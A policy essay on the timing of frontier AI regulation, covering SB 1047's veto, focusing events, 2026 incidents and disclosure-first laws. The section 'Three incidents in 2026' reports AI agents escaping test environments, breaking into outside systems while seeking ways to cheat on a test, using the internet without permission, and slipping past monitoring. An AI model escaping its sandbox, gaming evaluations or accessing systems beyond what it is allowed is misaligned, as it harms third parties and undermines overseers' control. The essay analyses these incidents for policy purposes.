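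Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a sudden leap, and each of the four ways of losing control independently has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one of the four is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that governments remain indifferent, the chance of all three conditions is 0.5 × 0.34 × 0.2, or about 3 per cent. If there is a 60 per cent chance that they fail to act in time for any reason, it rises to about 10 per cent. Even this may be too low, because a sudden leap leaves governments less time to act.

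Emergency powers reduce the danger of acting too late, but seizing a company's computers is drastic and would do a lot of damage if it were a mistake. The pandemic showed that governments can move quickly, but they did so only after the virus had begun to spread.

Ball also gives little attention to theft when listing ways to lose control. A hostile group wouldn't need to build a dangerous model if it could steal the weights, and the developer couldn't then monitor how the group used them. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to put protections in place before they started training a model.

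The main weakness in Ball's argument was that it relied heavily on what companies were already doing voluntarily, such as Meta's tests and OpenAI's monitoring. If those practices were good enough to make waiting safe, a law requiring them would have added little burden for the careful companies, and if some companies weren't following them, waiting was less safe than he thought. This problem was already visible in 2024, before later events tested his three conditions.

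### The supporters' case

Wiener argued that people usually respond to new technology by "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Senator Blumenthal had drawn much the same lesson from social media.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on AI, supported the bill in a letter with two other professors (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They admitted that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. They called the bill a "bare minimum", since developers would assess their own risks and wouldn't need a licence. So they were arguing only that the evidence was strong enough for these particular duties.

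Supporters of the bill also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no issue with being held accountable for reducing them. This doesn't follow, because a company has to pay for tests, lawyers and auditors whether or not the danger is real, and it may delay a harmless model for fear of a lawsuit.

In an article for *Fortune*, Bengio (2024) made a stronger argument about irreversibility. People were using a published AI model on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material, although its developer's terms forbade illegal use, and nobody could take the model back. This also answers part of Ball's argument. A company doesn't have to be fanatical to publish a harmful model, because it may underestimate what people will do with it. (Wiener's office helped to arrange the article.)

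Bengio also argued that making voluntary commitments compulsory would put competitors on an equal footing. The professors added in their letter that Congress was gridlocked, so waiting for a better federal law might mean having no law. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*.

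### Anthropic, OpenAI and Li

In its first letter on SB 1047, Anthropic offered its support only if legislators amended the bill. The company wanted it to hold developers responsible for results rather than tell them in advance how to prevent harm. Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, and on August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain.

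Anthropic described a dilemma very close to Collingridge's, in which AI's rapid progress made regulation urgent but also meant that nobody had settled on the best ways to reduce the risks. It thought serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years, and detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three. If misuse became possible after 18 months and developers settled on good practices after 30, a state that waited for those practices before regulating would be a year late.

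Anthropic proposed adaptable regulation, which would require a developer to have a safety process without dictating its contents. It thought SB 1047 mostly did this. Some companies had no safety framework or only a vague one, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading claims about its tests. But Anthropic worried that under the bill, officials could write rigid audit requirements and the attorney general could sue before any harm had happened.

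On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Its main argument was about who should regulate, not when. It argued that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. When it wrote that the AI revolution was "only just beginning", it was warning that California could lose engineers and companies, not asking for more evidence. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had already pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company couldn't have escaped it by moving its headquarters.

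Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised any provision of the bill (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). OpenAI's preference for federal action also depended partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which a new president could revoke. That risk was already clear in August 2024, and President Trump revoked the order five months later.

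Li (2024), also writing in *Fortune*, objected almost entirely to the bill's design. She argued that it would punish developers for misuse they couldn't predict, that its "kill switch" would scare people away from building on open models, and that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She was wrong about the kill switch, because the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the shutdown rule among several provisions that opponents misdescribed. But Li was right to worry about liability, because the bill made developers responsible for taking reasonable care over some versions that other people had modified.

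In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), an article for *TIME*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng argued that more research into harms should come before any rules. He also argued that legislators should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology, and compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The comparison is less apt for a model that a developer runs itself, because the developer can see many of its customers' requests and refuse some of them, while a motor maker can't watch how its motors are used.

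### Whether the bill could have kept up

SB 1047 required regular updates to its rules, which Newsom's message didn't mention. By January 2027, and every year after, a state agency would have had to revise both compute thresholds, set binding requirements for audits and issue new guidance on preventing critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the changes. Its members were to include experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and one person each from the AI industry and the open-source community.

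The main duty, "reasonable care", was a standard, so it could also have adapted without new rules. A court could have considered how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies. As the industry's practices improved, each developer would probably have had to improve its own.

The updating power had a serious gap because the agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum cost, which would rise only with inflation. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations without exceeding the minimum cost. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't have helped, because a model had to exceed both limits to be covered. The agency also couldn't have covered a dangerous specialised model that cost $20 million. These provisions therefore addressed much of Newsom's argument about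 adaptability, but not his argument about small models.

The bill's provisions for updating the law also didn't address the argument about evidence, since the power to update a law later isn't a reason to pass it now. But other parts of the bill would have produced evidence by giving the state audit reports, incident reports and yearly assessments of what each covered model could do, and by letting the attorney general request the full protocols. Casper and colleagues call such requirements process rules, and Newsom's wish for more empirical analysis was a good reason to adopt them.

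The argument that SB 1047 was premature is more convincing against its ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk". In 2024 developers were still working out how to measure such risks, so courts would have had little established practice to guide them. Cautious companies might then have held back useful models while bolder ones released similar models and risked being sued.

Newsom could not sign only part of the bill, but he could have asked the legislature to pass the provisions that would have produced information. Even Ball might have agreed, since he called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry" on a Lawfare podcast after the veto. The experts Newsom convened took a similar approach, as did SB 53 after them.

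Opponents had already got the bill changed. In April, Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) criticised a version that would have made developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability". By August, legislators had replaced this guarantee with a requirement to take reasonable care. The change took only months, which suggests that the bill's remaining design faults weren't a reason for a long delay.

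### What the delay cost

The Brussels think tank ECIPE (2024) argued in November that legislators have to weigh the harm from failed regulation against the risk of having none. It thought California had seen no immediate harm from inaction, whereas delay in the EU might have split the single market as member states passed different laws.

This was true but not very informative, because only two months had passed since the veto. Most of the bill's duties would not yet have taken effect, and a law against rare catastrophes would show few benefits in its first months. The more likely early harm was that the state did not receive information it otherwise would have.

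California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework took effect under SB 53, a year later than it would have under SB 1047. SB 53 left out SB 1047's yearly audits and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The first such audits in the United States will start in Illinois, two years after SB 1047's would have. Waiting clearly had a downside, though none of this proves that the bill would have prevented a particular harm.

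Newsom had a better case for waiting than most governments do. Both houses had passed the bill by large majorities and he had promised to work with them on another, so *q*, the chance of passing a law later in the earlier worked example, was high. The main effect of the veto was therefore probably to weaken California's eventual law rather than to risk having none. Whether waiting was worthwhile depends on how much the audits and release ban missing from the later law would have achieved, which nobody can observe now.

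### Whether the attempt backfired

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a retrospective for Tech Policy Press that December, Leicht (2024) argued that safety advocates had damaged their own cause by trying to regulate technology that didn't exist yet. He accepted that there was strong evidence for the risks, but was concerned about the political harm of acting on them so early.

First, advocates had to describe frightening scenarios to win support for strict rules. They usually added qualifications, but busy politicians remembered the scenarios. When later evidence suggested that AI's contribution to biological risk was still limited, the advocates lost credibility, and politicians might be slower to believe a better-founded warning. Second, a law against future harm is unpopular because its burdens come at once, while its benefits come later and may go unnoticed.

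The fight over SB 1047 also brought opponents together. Leicht observed that many of them kept opposing the bill even after legislators made substantial concessions. He expected them to be more effective next time because they already knew each other and had their arguments ready. He would have preferred advocates to focus on building expert bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which attracted much less resistance and could advise governments once the risks became clearer.

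Anthropic had made a similar point in its August letter, before the veto. It warned that one of the worst outcomes would be for people to associate preventing catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules", and it blamed some of the opposition on supporters who had taken this concern seriously only late in the process.

Later events support only part of Leicht's argument. Opponents did become better organised, notably through the fundraising network Leading the Future, but they didn't stop California, New York or Illinois from passing frontier AI laws within two years of his article. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the company said it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047. The failed bill may therefore have helped legislators find one that could pass, and it may also have made later proposals look moderate. But the three states' laws are weaker than SB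 1047 in important ways, as one would expect if the first attempt had used up some of the support for stricter rules.

Nobody can test how the two years without SB 1047 would have gone had it become law, so the question remains unsettled. Leicht accepts that his argument is less persuasive if AI's abilities jump suddenly without a large warning first. Like Ball, he was counting on a warning early and clear enough for governments to act on.

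## Whether warning events lead to law

Ball and Leicht both relied on a warning event, an incident or test result that shows a serious risk before it causes a catastrophe. For a warning to lead to a useful law, an event has to reveal the danger, someone has to notice it, and the people who know about it have to tell the public. Investigators then have to work out the cause, and legislators have to pass a law that fits the danger.

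Even if each of these six steps is likely, all six together may not be. If each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance that a warning leads to a fitting law is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Further warnings help, but the same legislature considers them all, so the last two steps may succeed for every warning or fail for every warning. In that case, three otherwise independent warnings raise the chance to about 51 per cent, and no number of warnings can raise it above 0.8², or 64 per cent.

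### Focusing events and the drug law of 1938

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that such an event rarely changes policy by itself. He described three "streams" that develop mostly separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon afterwards. Kingdon thought an event had more effect if it confirmed an existing worry or came alongside similar events.

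Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. In his account, the outcome depends largely on which groups are organised and ready, since some use the event to press for change while others try to contain it.

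The American drug law of 1938 is a case in which all six steps succeeded. In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children. Doctors noticed within weeks, and chemists soon identified the poison. But the law at the time didn't require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

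President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the agency learned of the deaths. The act required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress could move this quickly because it had been debating a stronger drug law since 1933. The bill had stalled, but the deaths revived it and led legislators to add the requirement for safety evidence.

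This is an encouraging precedent, but the law came only after more than 100 people had died. AI incidents mild enough for society to recover from easily may not prompt a legislature to act. People also remember the disasters that led to laws better than the ones that didn't, so famous cases probably make disasters seem more likely to produce laws than they are.

### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, largely because they were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident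 and the road ahead* (2026).

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

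The third incident had happened earlier but came to light last. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

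| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 16; OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 | 5 days, or 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | September 24 | 97 days |

### Noticing, disclosing and attributing

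OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, about six weeks earlier, an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant the agents' behavior in May was. On June 27 a monitoring tool had also alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

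OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but wasn't using it on these evaluations. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. So the second step failed for weeks inside a company that knew far more about its models than any legislature could.

The victims didn't always notice either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the Medicare breach.

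This seems to explain much of the difference in the delays. The victim told the public within days when it noticed the incident itself, but the public waited months when only the developer was in a position to know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to find and record the incident, and OpenAI took another 29 days or so to email the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days, so the government added to the delay too.

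By Birkland's definition, policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at the same time, which leaves little time to contain it. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least six weeks before the public did. A developer that learns of an incident first can choose when to disclose it and how to describe it, even if it doesn't intend to hide anything.

Attribution also depended on OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but that the company didn't know which model they used. OpenAI's investigators made the connection on July 20. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that four days later, other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date.

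The report came out on August 26, together with an independent analysis by METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the signs missed in May and June.

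Even after the cause was found, there was also much more room to argue about what the incidents meant than there is when a medicine proves poisonous. Anthropic regarded its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' values, since the models had been told they were in a simulation. It also noted that its newest model stopped once it recognised the target was real, but cautioned that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

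OpenAI's announcement made other disclosures more likely. It prompted Anthropic to begin its review, and Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in during testing. These disclosures are encouraging, but they suggest that serious incidents can stay hidden until someone has a reason to look for them.

### Pauses and calls for rules

The companies responded first. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found signs of a problem. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. It also began requiring staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These measures were quick and, by OpenAI's account, expensive, but each company could decide when to end its own.

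State attorneys general responded with powers they already had. Alabama's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve documents.

In September, AI companies began asking for stronger action. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* also reports the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

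President Trump rejected these appeals on September 14. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

The House had one week left before its break for the midterm elections. Members had already introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But consensus was hard to reach, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By September 16, the window for acting before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). In Kingdon's terms, Congress had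 a problem and plenty of proposals, but not the political conditions to pass a law.

The White House instead chose the voluntary accord, which Trump signed on September 29 with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP reports that the accord left room for future regulation. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the outside auditors that the accord calls for, but a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking a federal statute.

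### The midterms and the bills of December

On November 3 the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters were worried about rogue agents and how many about electricity bills. But a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

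*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and one House Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. This is a sharp change from the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted on whether to ban state AI laws for ten years.

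But none of the three had passed, and members hadn't settled who would handle the subject. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions.

The new majorities may also be too small. The Democrats need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor in early December.

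Congress moved much faster on AI chips. By December 3, five weeks after the spy scandal at Nvidia broke, the last committee chair whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort to remove a similar measure.

Legislators had been working on the chip bills for months before the scandal, as they had with the drug bill of 1937. The chip bills could also be added to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The frontier AI proposals had no such route into law, and their sponsors were still drafting or rewriting them. The two cases suggest that the speed of the response depends at least as much on what is ready as on how alarming the event is. But the chip bills weren't law yet either, and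 they had the advantage that members of both parties already wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

### Whether the proposals fit the danger

The AI Kill Switch Act is an example of a quick response that fails to address the problem that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system.

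But the bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased and being tested, so each of these three limits would have excluded it. The revenue threshold would presumably also exempt a successful model in its first year on sale.

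The SAFE AI Act draft, which came more than four months later, fits the incident better. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, have models tested before the companies use them internally, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Waiting a few months after a warning can therefore improve a law, if legislators are working on it in the meantime.

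The draft has a different timing problem, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the draft became law in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, two years after the break-in. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.

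Legislators can also learn too narrow a lesson. All three incidents were computer break-ins, and several bills respond specifically to that kind of incident. One would have the government develop guidelines for tracking and controlling agents, and another would let people sue over hacking by agents. These bills could be useful, but they would do little to stop someone from using a chatbot to plan a biological attack. Legislators learn most about the danger that caused the warning, and a different danger may do more damage later.

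### The 2024 case for waiting, two years on

Ball had argued that waiting would be a serious mistake only if models suddenly gained catastrophic abilities, nobody controlled them properly and governments remained indifferent. By December 2026, the evidence supported him on model abilities and mostly on governments, but not on control.

The leap hadn't happened in the form he described. Models had become much better at attacking computers, but the three incidents exposed data and credentials and caused no reported deaths. In cybersecurity, at least, serious warnings came before any catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the same would be true of biological weapons, where the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

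Ball was too confident that developers could keep control by spotting suspicious use and cutting off the user. In July, OpenAI was running the models itself, with reduced safeguards and without its best monitoring, so there was no suspicious user to cut off. Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests, and like OpenAI, it learned of them only afterwards. Both companies had more money and expertise than most, so it seems unwise to assume that others would do better.

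As Ball expected, governments weren't indifferent. Legislators from both parties wrote bills, but passed none of them. His timescale of 6 to 18 months gives Congress until January 2028 to act on the July break-in, so the lack of a law so far doesn't prove him wrong. He also hoped that clearer evidence would produce better proposals, and the SAFE AI Act draft is some evidence that it did.

### Two ways to read the record

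On an optimistic reading, the system responded within months. Companies stopped work that was valuable to them, prosecutors opened investigations, and several industry leaders called for restraint. The Trump administration acted despite the president's opposition to regulation. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The 1938 drug law came eight months after the first reports of deaths, even though Congress had started work on it years earlier. The same interval after the Hugging Face break-in would end in March 2027, so it is too early to say that Congress has failed.

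On a pessimistic reading, a series of warnings produced no federal statute even under unusually favourable conditions. Hugging Face had the skill to detect the intrusion, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and leading companies asked for regulation. A future warning could easily lack all three. If a developer with less to gain from openness broke into a company that didn't notice, legislators might never hear about it.

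The pessimistic reading seems more relevant to a legislature deciding whether to wait. The incidents changed how companies behaved and probably raised *q*, the chance of passing a law later, but by December they hadn't led to a new binding federal duty.

The states might act sooner than Congress. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Republican legislator in Utah plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew the bill earlier in 2026. States still have this option partly because there is no federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year came through an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. Australia's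 government may also introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus could help legislators understand an incident sooner, but only after a victim or developer has disclosed it.

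## Requiring disclosure before requiring controls

Legislators who can't agree on what AI developers must do to prevent a catastrophe can still require them to report what they know. People who disagree about the danger of frontier AI have often agreed that the law should first require practices that produce information and are easy to undo, and leave limits on the models themselves until later. Sceptics and people who are more worried can each expect the reports to support their view.

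Requiring disclosure first addresses both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Reports reduce the information problem. They also reduce the power problem, because an agency that has been reading them will have the staff and contacts to act later. This works only if the reports contain useful information and someone has the authority to act on them.

### How opponents came to agree

Dean Ball had argued for waiting, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed with him about SB 1047. Just over two weeks after the veto, they published a joint proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They were both deeply uncertain about how capable AI would become, and both worried that the leading companies no longer published most of their advanced research. The public might therefore support harmful laws, or fail to support necessary ones, because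 it didn't know what the companies were building. They proposed four measures, which could be either legal duties or voluntary commitments:

- A developer would announce when it first saw a major new capability in a model, as measured by its own safety plan. It wouldn't have to explain how it achieved this, and the government could keep its name secret.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from mistakes.
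- It would publish a "safety case", its argument for why its models won't cause a catastrophe. It could remove trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.
- Employees could report extreme risks or violations of the law without retaliation, under rules based on those in SB 1047.

The first measure is the most ambitious because it applies to models still in development. But a developer could avoid most announcements by defining a "major" capability narrowly in its safety plan.

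In the same month, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, by April 2026. The company described safety frameworks like its own as a "prototype" for regulation. It wanted laws requiring developers to publish their frameworks and test results, with some way to verify them. It admitted that a developer could comply by declaring very weak safeguards, so it also wanted regulators to encourage better ones. For example, a regulator could list the dangers that a framework must address and leave the details to each developer. By the April 2026 deadline, California's disclosure law was in force, but Congress had passed nothing similar.

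The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto reached a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025). Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* summarises the report's central idea as "trust but verify" and says the report favours policies that generate new evidence, such as disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of harmful incidents.

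Bommasani, who worked on the California report, had also led the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised for asking for strong evidence before strict rules. The report still didn't propose a specific law, but it moved closer to the critics' view that governments should make developers produce the evidence.

Major AI companies were leaving much undisclosed. Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance* cites the California report's figures from a 2024 transparency index, in which the companies' average scores for openness were 34 per cent on training data, 31 per cent on reducing risks and 15 per cent on effects after release. The California report also recommended legal protection for outsiders who test models for safety. But it warned that officials would struggle to define a reportable incident and might lack the staff to read the incident reports, according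 to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball developed the idea further with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and the government understand the risks. They would apply the law to large developers rather than to particular models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

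They give three main reasons:

- Compute is hard to count. If a training run fails halfway and restarts, for example, officials have to decide whether the wasted computing counts. Two states with the same threshold could reach different answers.
- If a law covered only models with a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for that ability. This resembles the problem that the Prodigy ruling created for online services that screened messages.
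- Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might have a capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model that knows a lot, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A developer might also fail to vet its staff or protect its research secrets.

Applying the law to companies rather than individual models also makes it easier to decide when they must report. A law that requires a report for each "new model" has to define what is new, which is hard because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest reports at regular intervals, plus an extra one when a developer makes a decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

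The California report cautions against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, which seems to count against a spending test, and calls compute thresholds possibly the most attractive option. But Inside Global Tech gives employee numbers as an example of such a characteristic, and a company with 200 staff and a $2 billion research budget would escape a test based on staff but not one based on spending. The more serious weakness of the spending test is that dangerous abilities might become cheap enough for small companies to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to that.

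The three state laws combine the two approaches, with a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold for companies. The company with the $2 billion research budget would not count as "large" if it earned only $100 million a year. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed closing this gap by covering developers above a compute threshold if they have either high AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

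### Building the government's capacity

A government also needs people who can understand what developers tell it. Winter and Bullock argue that competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are clear may not have one ready. They want governments to prepare to regulate by acquiring powers to gather information, protecting whistleblowers, sharing information with close allies and learning to test models before release. They also want definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute.

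Winter and Bullock say these measures would put only negligible burdens on AI companies, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems right for hiring experts or setting up a secure reporting channel. The claim is less convincing for mandatory testing, which could delay a release and take up the developer's staff time. Still, the government could start with the measures that burden companies least.

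Their proposal also avoids a problem with the precautionary principle, which they say gives little guidance on what to regulate when nobody knows what the danger is. A capable agency could be useful against several dangers, including some nobody has thought of yet. But once it exists, it may look for things to regulate, so legislators might want to limit its powers at first.

### When a practice is ready to become law

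These arguments suggest five questions for legislators who are considering whether to make a voluntary practice compulsory:

- Do developers already do it? If several do, the duty is probably workable.
- Can outsiders check it? Otherwise, the duty mainly burdens the companies that comply honestly.
- Is its effect known? A duty that turns out to be useless can still create a false sense of safety.
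- Is a mistaken rule cheap to reverse? This is Collingridge's test, applied to the law.
- Would a breach be grave? If so, legislators have a reason to act even when the other answers are uncertain.

The table applies these questions to seven practices. Most of the answers are matters of judgement.

| Practice | Do developers already do it? | Can outsiders check it? | Is its effect known? | Is a mistake cheap to reverse? | Would a breach be grave? | Ready to become law? |
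|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Reporting incidents | Unevenly | Often only through a victim or employee | Fairly well, from other industries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Unevenly | Yes, in court | Partly | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Outside audit | Unevenly | Yes | Not yet | Mostly | Sometimes | Yes, after a delay |
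| Security standards | Partly | Yes, by inspection and test attacks | Partly | Partly | Yes | A general duty is, but detailed rules aren't |
| Capability limits | Rarely | Poorly | No | No | Yes | Not as a general rule |
| Licensing | No | Yes | Not for AI | No | Yes | Not yet |

Legislators shouldn't just count the favourable answers, because that would usually favour paperwork over anything that stops a dangerous model. For example, nobody can recover stolen model weights, so it makes sense to require security before officials know exactly which measures work best. Anthropic's framework would require a security programme suited to the consequences of a theft, with regular test attacks, rather than a fixed list of equipment.

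The first question also needs care because it gives companies some influence over what becomes law. They can drop a useful practice before legislators copy it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Existing practice is good evidence that a duty is feasible, but a duty may be a good idea even if no company currently follows it.

Audits are a borderline case. Anthropic acknowledges that there isn't yet a mature group of independent evaluators, but would still require developers to hire an evaluator within six months of a law being enacted. It also worries that developers will choose the most lenient evaluators, and suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Evaluators are also limited in what they can publish. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how evaluators such as METR have to justify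 in advance each piece of information they want to share. The public may therefore learn little from an audit law unless the law also protects auditors' right to publish criticism.

### What the three states require

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois later adopted similar laws.

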